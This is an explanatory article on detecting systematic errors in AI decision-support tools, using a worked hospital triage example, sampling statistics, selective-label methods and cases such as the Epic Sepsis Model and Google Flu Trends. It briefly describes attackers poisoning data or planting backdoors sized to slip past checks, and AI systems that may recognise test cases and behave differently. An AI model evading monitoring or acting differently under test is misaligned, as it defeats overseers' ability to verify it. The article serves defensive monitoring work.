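# Detecting systematically distorted outputs from AI decision-support systems that continue to function normally

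## How a system that works normally can be systematically wrong

An AI decision-support system is software that scores, ranks, classifies or advises, and leaves the decision to a person or a later step in a process. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may need urgent care, and banks use them to score loan applications. In US medicine, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support functions from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which functions the agency thinks qualify. An excluded tool does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after sale, according to *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone. Noticing errors in those tools is mostly up to the developer and the hospital.

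The errors can be large while the software runs as usual. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, describes the older case of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at one large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

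### Random error and systematic distortion

Every such system makes mistakes, and detection depends on whether they cancel out. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. Random error, in the JCGM's definition, varies unpredictably, and its average is generally taken to be zero. If a bathroom scale reads a little high on some mornings and a little low on others, averaging a month of weighings mostly cancels this random error. If the scale also adds two kilograms every time, the average will still be about two kilograms too high, even after a year of weighings.

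Systematic distortion is error that goes in the same direction for an identifiable kind of case, so it does not average out. In a decision-support system, it may affect only some cases, such as patients from one district or scans from one machine. Running the system again on the same case does not help, because it will probably be wrong in the same way.

It helps to know the true outcome of a case, meaning what it turned out to be, established independently of the system. For a triage tool, this could be the verdict of doctors who review the patient's record without seeing the tool's flag, since the flag could sway them. True outcomes often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never come at all. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of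 good outcome data among the main barriers to monitoring.

### Why uptime, speed and error logs do not measure correctness

Engineers typically monitor a running service by measuring whether it is up, how fast it responds, and how many requests end in an error. Rao and colleagues call this operational monitoring and distinguish it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. A server logs a success when it delivers a reply, without checking the reply against the patient's true outcome, which usually isn't known yet.

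*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a clear case from a stress test of a gateway, the software layer that routes requests to several suppliers' language models. Two processes serving the same conversation each read the stored history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, so the second write erased the first. The model then answered from a conversation with missing turns, and its answers got worse. Every request still returned a success code, and measures of speed, errors and server health did not change. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they were also scoring how well the model kept to its persona, and those scores dropped when many sessions ran at once. They call this kind of failure silent, as opposed to a loud failure, which triggers an alarm. The fault was also systematic, because it always removed information and it affected conversations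 with overlapping requests.

Systems built on language models can fail in a worse way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one running agent system, builds on the older term "gray failure", which describes a cloud service that degrades while its failure detectors report that it is healthy. The study adds the term "fail-plausible" for output in which an error from another component gets into the model's input and the model turns it into believable prose. The reader gets a false answer where a simpler program would have left a gap. Because the study covers only one system, it shows that this happens but not how often.

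In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) labelled 36 publicly documented incidents and found that in 19 of them (53%) no alert fired; people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 are failures of the evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31 (45%). The labels are Bajaj's own, and court records and regulatory filings over-represent severe incidents. Roughly half of these documented failures therefore triggered no alert, and the count excludes failures that nobody noticed.

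### The hospital example

Even a direct measure of correctness can hide a serious fault if it is a single overall figure. In the hospital example, an invented triage tool processes 1,000 patients a day, 100 of whom need urgent review. It flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so staff get 170 flags a day. Its sensitivity, the share of cases needing action that it flags, is 80%.

One district supplies 50 of the patients, 5 of them urgent. Normally the tool flags 4 of those 5. Then something goes wrong and it flags only 2, while its results for all other patients stay the same.

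| | Urgent patients a day | Flagged before | Flagged after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The district | 5 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Everywhere else | 95 | 76 | 76 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole hospital | 100 | 80 | 78 | 80% | 78% |

Sensitivity in the district has halved, from 80% to 40%, but overall sensitivity has fallen only from 80% to 78%, and daily flags from 170 to 168. The overall figure is a weighted average in which the district counts for only 5% (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%). Even if the tool missed every urgent patient from the district, overall sensitivity would still be 76%. If it flagged two more of the other 95 urgent patients, the overall figure would return to 80%.

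The tool used to miss one urgent patient a day from the district and now misses three, or about 730 more a year.

A difference of two flags a day is also too small to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose exactly 100 urgent patients arrive every day and the tool flags each patient independently at random. The daily total would still have a standard deviation of about 10, so totals between 160 and 180 would be routine. Real days vary more, because the number of urgent patients changes too.

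Real systems have the same problem. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to spot enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its overall sensitivity was 47%. Across the groups that hospital records usually define, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. When an algorithm sorted the images into 15 groups, using features of the images and the model's own predictions, the range widened to 10% to 98%. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model called nearly every heart enlarged, including the healthy ones. Some of the spread comes from sorting by the model's predictions, since a group made up largely of positive predictions will have high sensitivity almost automatically. But the recorded categories seem to have been too coarse. Sensitivity was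 43% for all images showing support devices, such as chest tubes, but 15% in one of the discovered groups, which the researchers linked to support devices and an unknown factor.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups for which a model's performance has decayed far more than for the rest. It recommends that domain experts set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum decay the search should look for. If the hospital's experts set the minimum size at a tenth of all patients, the search would not be designed to find the failing district, which is smaller than that.

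### What a check compares, and how often it errs

To detect that the district has changed, a check must compare current behaviour with a reference period, or baseline, which is a stretch of past operation believed to be sound. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) pairs two tests. The first checks whether performance has dropped by more than an acceptable margin since before deployment, and the second checks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. The second matters when performance was already bad in the reference period. If sensitivity in the district had been 40% from the first day, a comparison with the past would show no drop, but a minimum of, say, 70% would reveal the problem. Both tests use averages over all patients, a limit that the paper acknowledges, so the hospital would have to run them separately for each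 district. Some operators may have no baseline. At the workshops behind the NIST report, practitioners were still asking whether anyone had established one.

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm on any day with 150 flags or fewer. Under the simple assumptions above, the alarm would go off on about 2.4% of days when the tool is sound. This is the check's false alarm rate, or how often it signals a problem when there is none. It differs from the tool's own error of flagging a healthy patient. With the district failing, the alarm would go off on about 3.8% of days. This is the check's power, the probability that it signals a problem of a given size when that problem exists.

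An alarm that sounds on 3.8% of bad days and 2.4% of good days is nearly useless against this fault, though it would catch a failure that halved the flags everywhere. Raising the threshold to 160 would catch more bad days but also cause more false alarms. Counting flags within the district, or gathering enough cases with true outcomes, would work better.

### Four sources of distortion

The right check depends on what has gone wrong and where. Before the system is used, developers choose an outcome for the model to predict and train the model on past cases. In use, staff and instruments record a patient's data, and software carries the data to the model and converts it into the form the model requires. The model computes a score, a threshold turns the score into a flag, and a screen shows the flag to a doctor.

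**The world changes.** This enters at the start of the path, through changes in the patients and in how people record them. The software runs as before, but today's cases no longer resemble the ones it learned from. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the things that shift. It adds that the retrospective tests and static benchmarks behind many devices "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". In the hospital example, a care home might open in the district, and its elderly residents might have serious infections without the fever that the model relies on. Such changes are called drift, which means a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and true outcomes.

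**The data or the software breaks.** The patients have not changed, but there is a fault in the data or software between the patient record and the screen. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which medication alerts fired wrongly or failed to fire. A common cause was an error in the list of drug routes used by the alert's rule. The list included routes that do not carry the drug through the whole body, as with some creams and eye drops. A faulty list produces the same error for every prescription it affects. Often nobody has edited the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* names new software releases, workflows and hospital policies as causes. A supplier may also change the model behind the interface without telling its customers.

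Recall figures give only a loose idea of how common such faults are. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 113 recalls of 40 devices, 85 of them for software issues. Some of these issues, such as scans sent to multiple patients, could produce a plausible result for the wrong person, but others, such as delays in starting the hardware, are obvious to any user. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* gives a narrower figure of 10 recalled devices, out of 903 authorized, with reports of questionable or unexpected output. Because someone has to notice a fault before it can lead to a recall, a low number is only weak evidence that such faults are rare.

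**The system predicts the wrong thing.** The hospital's archive has no column for "needed urgent review", so the developers might use "admitted to intensive care within a day" as a stand-in. If doctors used to admit fewer patients from the district than equally sick patients from elsewhere, the model learns to score the district low, and its scores look correct in every test against admissions. Bajaj describes a similar problem in the training of language models. Developers train the model to score well with a second model that stands in for human judgment, and past a certain point the score keeps rising while people like the output less. This kind of fault is present before launch, so it causes no drop in performance afterwards.

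**Someone corrupts the system.** An attacker can plant or alter training data (data poisoning), build in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a backdoor), or edit records on their way in and flags on their way out. The attacker may also tamper with the records of true outcomes that a check depends on. Unlike a new care home or a faulty list, an attacker who knows the hospital's checks can deliberately keep the damage small enough to pass them, for instance by confining it to one district.

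On the ward, all four causes can look the same, with too few flags for one group of patients. The checks compare different things, so they can expose different causes.

| Source of distortion | Where it enters | Checks that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Patients, and the way staff record and treat them | Drift monitoring by subgroup; a random sample checked by hand; estimates of accuracy before true outcomes arrive |
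| Data or software breaks | Data feeds, code lists, the supplied model, the display | Repeated tests on a fixed set of cases; drift monitoring; comparison with independent data |
| The system predicts the wrong thing | Choice of the outcome used in training | Hand-checked sample and independent data, both judged by real need; audit |
| Someone corrupts it | Anywhere, including the records used for checking | Audit; inspection of the model and its training data; independent data out of the attacker's reach |

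## Checking a random sample of cases by hand

The most direct way to learn how often the triage tool is wrong is to pick patients at random, have doctors decide which needed urgent review, and compare their answers with the tool's flags. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

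Hospitals that do monitor their tools often rely on staff to report errors. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built. Software tracks how often each one runs, when it crashes and whether its inputs have changed. When an algorithm finishes normally but produces a bad result, the team often finds out because someone noticed and filed a ticket. For three algorithms that outline organs and other structures, the team can also compare the output with versions that people corrected. Checking a random sample of cases by hand also finds errors that nobody noticed.

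The sample has to come from the full list of patients the tool processed, including those it did not flag. Doctors who review only flagged records can find false alarms but not the patients the tool missed, who are all in the unflagged group. Before the review, someone removes the flag and the score from each record, along with anything staff wrote because of them. The doctors judge each record as it stood when the tool ran and write down their verdict before anyone compares it with the tool's output.

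Unflagged cases matter most where no person looks at them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss tools that would report an X-ray as normal without a radiologist. UK rules currently forbid this because a human operator must sign off every report, although one company, Oxipit, already has a European CE mark for such a product. Radiology departments usually look for reading errors through discrepancy audits, but these depend on radiologists being involved in reporting. Staff also report too few adverse events involving medical devices for those reports to fill the gap. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal, but they do not specify how many.

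### How many cases to check

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of all cases. The chance that one randomly drawn case is unaffected is 1 − p, and the chance that n cases are all unaffected is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one affected case, that product has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If a fraction p of the system's outputs are wrong, a random sample needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For example, if one in 1,000 X-rays labeled "normal" shows a disease that the system missed, radiologists would have to re-read about 3,000 of them.

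The formula also works in reverse. If reviewers check n cases and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. Manufacturers use this rule, which they call the Success-Run Theorem, for acceptance testing. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), which deals with automated inspection of high-risk medical devices, gives 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical settings. Meeting them requires 299 cases without a failure.

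In the hospital example, the fault in the district adds 2 misses per 1,000 patients, so p is 0.002 and n is about 1,500. A sample of that size would probably include at least one of the extra misses, but reviewers could not tell it from the others. The tool would miss about 30 urgent patients in the sample without the fault and about 33 with it. To detect the fault, reviewers would have to show that overall sensitivity had dropped from 80% to 78%. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, that takes about 2,500 urgent cases, which means reviewing about 25,000 patients.

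### Sampling by group

The same fault is easy to detect by sampling only within the district, where sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 40%. Suppose reviewers draw patients from the district until they have found 10 who needed urgent review, and raise an alarm if the tool caught 5 or fewer of them. The number caught follows a binomial distribution. The chance of 5 or fewer is 3.3% if the tool is working properly (the false alarm rate) and 83% if it has the fault (the power).

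One in ten district patients is urgent, so reviewers who sample only district patients need about 100 reviews (usually between 70 and 130) to find 10 urgent ones. If they sampled from the whole hospital, they would need about 2,000, because only 5 in every 1,000 patients are both urgent and from the district. This is why it helps to use stratified sampling, in which the hospital fixes how many patients to review in each group instead of leaving it to chance.

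A random sample can contain too few cases of a rare condition to show how well a system detects it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a random sample of 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department. Only 4 showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the AI found 3. Its sensitivity was therefore 75%, but with only four cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Of the patients the AI cleared of a pneumothorax, 99.7% did not have one, which the review attributes mostly to the rarity of the condition.

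To get an overall figure, a hospital that samples by group has to weight each group's result by that group's share of urgent patients. A plain average of the results for the district and everywhere else would give 60% instead of 78%.

The sample size also has to allow for the number of groups. If there are 20 districts of the same size and no reason to suspect one in particular, reviewing 100 cases from each again takes 2,000 reviews. Testing all 20 districts makes at least one false alarm more likely than testing only one.

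| Urgent cases checked per district | Alarm if the tool caught | False alarm rate in one district | Power | Chance of a false alarm in at least one of 20 districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 63% | 12% |
| 20 | 10 or fewer | 0.3% | 87% | 5% |

Under the first rule, a hospital with a sound tool would get a false alarm in about half of its rounds. The last rule reduces this to one round in twenty and keeps the power high, but it takes about 4,000 reviews. Using the first rule everywhere and then drawing a fresh sample from any district that sets off the alarm would take fewer reviews.

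Sampling by group doesn't help if the hospital picks the wrong groups. When Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into groups, the worst groups did not match any single category in the hospital records. If a hospital samples by district, a fault in one scanner used by patients from every district would be diluted in each sample.

### Combining checked and unchecked cases

Doctors' time limits the number of checked cases, while the tool produces predictions for everyone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. Their method estimates an average, such as the share of patients who need urgent review, in two steps. It takes the average prediction over the many unchecked cases, then subtracts the average amount by which the predictions were too high in the few checked ones:

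estimate = average of f over the N unchecked cases − average of (f − Y) over the n checked cases,

where f is the prediction and Y the true outcome.

Suppose the tool flags 1,700 of 10,000 unchecked patients, or 17%. Doctors check another 500 at random and find that the tool wrongly flagged 45 and missed 10. Its flags therefore overstate the need by (45 − 10)/500, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

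The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N).

When N is large, the second term is close to zero, and the width of the interval depends on how much the tool's errors vary. If they vary less than the outcomes, the interval is narrower than the one from the checked cases alone. In this example they vary more, because the tool is wrong about 11% of patients and only 10% are urgent. The interval is ±2.9 points, compared with ±2.6 for the 500 checked patients alone, so adding the 10,000 extra cases makes the estimate less precise.

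*PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by putting a weight, λ, on the predictions. A weight of 0 leaves them out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The procedure calculates the best value from the data. Here it is about 0.43, which narrows the interval to ±2.2 points. Without predictions, doctors would have to check about 710 patients to get the same precision.

The hospital most wants to know how many urgent patients the tool misses. The tool's own flag is useless as the prediction for this purpose because it amounts to predicting that no unflagged patient is urgent. The hospital would need something that carries information about the misses, such as the risk score behind the flag or a second model's score.

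The method makes no assumption about how good the predictions are, but in its basic form it requires that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population and that the model was not trained on the checked cases. If doctors check only the patients whose records are easy to find, the correction will be right for those patients but may not be right for others.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to estimating accuracy itself. The method uses the scores that several models gave to the same cases, and fits a statistical model of how those scores relate to true outcomes from 20 to 100 checked cases and 1,000 unchecked ones. Across five datasets, including hospital records from the Boston area, this cut the error of the accuracy estimates to about a fifth of what the checked cases gave alone.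 The estimates improve because the method infers the outcomes of unchecked patients from their scores. If every model scores the district's sickest patients low, the method will probably infer that they are well. Only the few checked cases could correct that mistake, and methods that use no checked cases lack this protection.

### Cases with known answers

Most of the 100 patients reviewed in the district turn out not to be urgent. The hospital can avoid these reviews by using cases whose answer it already knows. It can send ten records of urgent patients from the district through the tool along with the day's real ones. This allows the same test as before, with a 3% false alarm rate and 83% power, without a doctor having to review anyone.

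Airports have long tested their security staff with planted threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that X-ray machines at many airports add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Real threats are so rare that airports could hardly measure screeners' performance without these fakes. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of them. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

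The fakes have to look real, but they often don't. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the doctored images, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws may get better at detecting the fakes without getting better at detecting real weapons.

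Forensic laboratories face the same difficulty with proficiency tests, in which they receive samples with known answers. In an open test, the staff know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes two ways this makes the results look better: laboratories measure a test sample several times and report the average, though they would measure a real sample only once, and people take more care when they know someone is watching. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as ordinary work.

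The Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind tests in several departments. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center first studied how evidence normally arrives in each department, so that the mock cases would pass as real. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock cases in which examiners had to say whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. The center aims for blind cases to equal about 5% of the firearms section's usual output.

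The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. The rate was 74% when the items came from different guns and 31% when they came from the same gun. A reviewer who counted only errors would have missed this difference. Part of the gap is probably due to the test design, because the laboratory deliberately included hard comparisons between guns of the same class.

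For the triage tool, planted records should enter at the start of the data feed, as real ones do, so that they also pass through the code lists and conversions that could be broken. Someone then has to remove them before a nurse tries to find the patients. The planted patients must also resemble the ones the tool gets wrong. If the tool misjudges care-home residents who have serious infections without fever, a test in which every planted patient has a fever will miss the problem. Some AI systems may also detect that an artificial case is a test and behave differently.

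### When outcomes exist only for some cases

Outcomes that a hospital already has can make the tool look more sensitive than it is if flagged patients are tested more often than others. Hospitals are tempted to use them because reviewing records by hand is expensive. Suppose a blood test shows who was urgent, and doctors order it for every flagged patient but for only a tenth of the others. Over ten days with the fault, the district has 50 urgent patients. The tool flags 20 and misses 30, but only 3 of those 30 get the blood test. The hospital therefore knows of only 23 urgent patients, 20 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 87% when the true figure is 40%.

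Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a court cannot learn whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from work on small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer granted, but there were no such records when the system would have granted a loan that the officer refused.

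Counting each tested, unflagged patient ten times gives 20 out of 50, the correct 40%. This works only if the tested patients resemble the untested ones, and doctors do not choose whom to test at random. They can see a patient's colour and hear the breathing, which may not be in the record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a further problem. Some people are so easy for experts to classify that their outcomes are never observed, and weighting cannot correct for this because there are no observed cases in that group to weight.

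Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve the problem of unknown outcomes by using differences between decision-makers. Their method, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge, who releases the most defendants and so leaves the fewest unknown outcomes. From the defendants this judge released, the model selects the riskiest for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The model's failure rate can then be compared with the stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar defendants, and it cannot be made at release rates above the most lenient judge's. A hospital could do something similar with wards that differ in how readily they order the blood test.

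Where outcomes are still missing, the hospital can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose reviewers draw 100 patients from the district but cannot judge 10 of them, all unflagged, because their records are incomplete. Among the other 90 they find 9 urgent patients, of whom the tool flagged 7. If none of the 10 was urgent, sensitivity is 7/9, or 78%. If all of them were, it is 7/19, or 37%. With a range this wide, the reviewers cannot tell whether the tool is sound or failing.

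Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, measured such bounds with 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes missing and judged them too loose to be useful in practice. They prefer to estimate the probability of each missing outcome, fill in the gaps at random many times using those probabilities, and report the spread of results. These results are reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If the model that estimates them makes the same errors as the triage tool, the filled-in outcomes will repeat those errors.

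A more cautious way to narrow the bounds is to state an assumption and check how much the result depends on it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) assumes a limit on how far the missing outcomes may differ from the observed ones in otherwise similar cases. If the hospital can justify assuming that at most 2 of the 10 missing patients were urgent, the lower bound rises from 37% to 64%.

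They also ask how different the cases with missing outcomes would have to be from the others to overturn a conclusion. At an Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how different the applicants without a loan would have to be for that gap to disappear. In the district, sensitivity drops below 50% only if at least 6 of the 10 missing patients were urgent. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact number.

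An experiment can sometimes do better. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomize whether staff see the AI's advice. Such a trial measures exactly how much the advice improves or worsens staff decisions, even though some outcomes stay hidden. It gives only bounds on how well the AI system would decide on its own, though they are tighter than those from a comparison with the most lenient decision-maker. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise offers only partial answers when the decision-maker saw information the algorithm lacked.

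### Outcomes that are altered, late or wrong

Acting on the tool's advice can change the outcome the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as urgent if they get worse within a day. The tool flags 80 of 100 urgent patients, and prompt treatment stops half of those 80 from getting worse. The records then contain 40 flagged and 20 unflagged patients who got worse. The tool therefore appears to have caught 67% of urgent patients when it caught 80%, and more effective treatment would lower the apparent rate further.

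D'Amour describes how to avoid this problem by defining the outcome as what would have happened under one fixed decision, such as granting the loan. For triage, the doctors can ask whether the patient needed urgent review, given what the record contained when the tool ran, and ignore what happened next.

Delayed outcomes cause a different error. Dervovic and Cashmore give the example of fraud detection, where some verdicts arrive well before others. The early ones are rarely typical. In a hospital, a flagged patient may have a confirmed diagnosis within hours, while a missed one may go home and return a week later, so the tool's most recent results look better than they are. The hospital can wait until every patient in a batch has had, say, 30 days of follow-up, but by then the fault in the district will have added about 60 missed patients. Doctors who judge the records by hand can give an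 answer sooner, though with less information.

Those doctors also make mistakes, and even a few matter when urgent cases are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 2% of the 900 non-urgent patients urgent. That adds 18 people to the list of urgent cases, and the tool will have flagged only about 2 of them. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to about 69%, although the tool has not changed. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes more generally that random mistakes in the recorded outcomes raise a model's measured error without making the model worse. These mistakes can also be more common in some groups. According to the review, the oldest patients had the most wrong labels in standard chest X-ray datasets, so an apparent gap between age groups may come partly from the labels.

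Consistent mistakes by reviewers are harder to deal with because they can hide the fault in the tool. If the doctors, like the tool, expect a serious infection to come with a fever, they will agree with it about the care-home residents, and the review will find nothing wrong. A second reviewer helps only if that person does not share the expectation. The Houston laboratory has a second examiner verify every comparison, and its blind cases test both examiners together. A hospital can test its reviewers in the same way by adding the records of a few patients with firmly established diagnoses to the sample without telling the reviewers.

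## Comparing the output with independent data and other models

When reviewers may share the triage tool's assumptions, the hospital can compare the tool's output with information from an independent source. If that information already exists, the comparison can also cover more patients than doctors have time to review.

### What makes a source independent

A second source helps only if its errors have different causes from the tool's errors. This is most likely when other people collected the data by another method, had no stake in the tool's success, and used none of the same source data.

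Suppose ambulance crews rate how ill each patient is on the way to the hospital. They use their own instruments, work for another organisation and record the rating before the tool runs. They also gain nothing if the tool looks accurate, whereas the managers who bought it might.

The tool's output and the data used to check it may still share an upstream source. If hospital software copies the ambulance crew's temperature readings into the patient record, and the tool reads them there, a faulty thermometer will distort both the crew's readings and the tool's output. Apparently separate sources can also share a list of diagnosis codes or a supplier's database. To find this overlap, someone has to trace each source back to the person or instrument that first recorded the data.

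Crews may also share the tool's reliance on fever, just as the reviewing doctors might.

### Setting up the comparison

After choosing a source, the hospital has to make sure both sets of records describe the same patients at the same time. Only some patients from the district arrive by ambulance, so the hospital compares the ratings with the flags only for those patients. It uses the tool's first output after arrival, because later outputs may depend on what hospital staff have written. It also decides in advance which ratings count as severe.

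The ratings and the flags will never match exactly, so the hospital needs a tolerance. It can set one by measuring how far the two differ during the reference period and how much that difference varies.

Suppose crews rate 90 patients from the district as severe each month, and 60 of them need urgent review. A sound tool flags 80% of those 60 and 10% of the other 30, or 51 in total. With the fault, it flags only 40% of the 60, so the total drops to 27. If the hospital raises an alarm at 43 or fewer, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months and almost certainly catch the fault. The hospital can do this without knowing which 60 patients were urgent, as long as it knows that the tool normally flags about 51 of the 90.

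An alarm could also mean that the crews have changed how they rate patients. If the same crews serve other districts and the flags there still match the ratings as usual, the tool is the more likely cause.

### Errors that stay on one side

Google Flu Trends, an early case from around 2010, shows why the direction of the differences matters as well as their size. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official figures from surveillance reports, typically with a delay of about two weeks.

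Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some terms fit only because they were popular in winter, such as searches about high school basketball. The engineers removed those by hand, but the first version of their model still missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

The version that replaced it was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and its estimate reached more than double the CDC's figure in the 2012–2013 season. The other eight weeks could split those 100 into at most nine runs, so at least one run lasted 12 weeks or more. An alarm for 12 consecutive errors in the same direction would therefore have caught the problem, regardless of the size of the errors. If each week's error were equally likely to be high or low, the chance of all 12 weeks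 in a given stretch being too high would be only 1 in 4,096.

A simple projection from old CDC data was also more accurate than Google Flu Trends. It was off by 0.31 percentage points on average, compared with 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did add some useful information.

The most likely cause was changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. They could not affect the CDC's figures in the same way, because those did not come from searches.

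### A good match with the wrong target

Independent data can also show that a system predicts the wrong thing. US health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared this score with costs and illness for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

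They grouped patients by score and checked whether the average outcome in each group was the same for both races. In symbols, with R for the score and Y for the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The score passed when Y was the patient's medical costs in the following year, but failed when Y was illness. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

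The two results are compatible because the developers had trained the model to predict cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the distortion. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

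The count of chronic conditions is not a fully independent measure, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. But if Black patients received less care, the records probably missed more of their illnesses, so the real gap may have been wider.

The maker of the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined health and cost, without changing the rest of the method. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

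The hospital can run the same test on its triage tool, which might have been trained to predict admissions to intensive care. Among patients with equal scores, it would compare those from the district with those from elsewhere, first on how often they were admitted and then on how often doctors judged that they needed urgent review. If the admission rates match but more of the district's patients needed urgent review, the tool is predicting admission instead of need.

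### When doctors' actions define the outcome

The Epic Sepsis Model also had a problem with its target. Its developer, Epic Systems, had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would get 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, and the model identified only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

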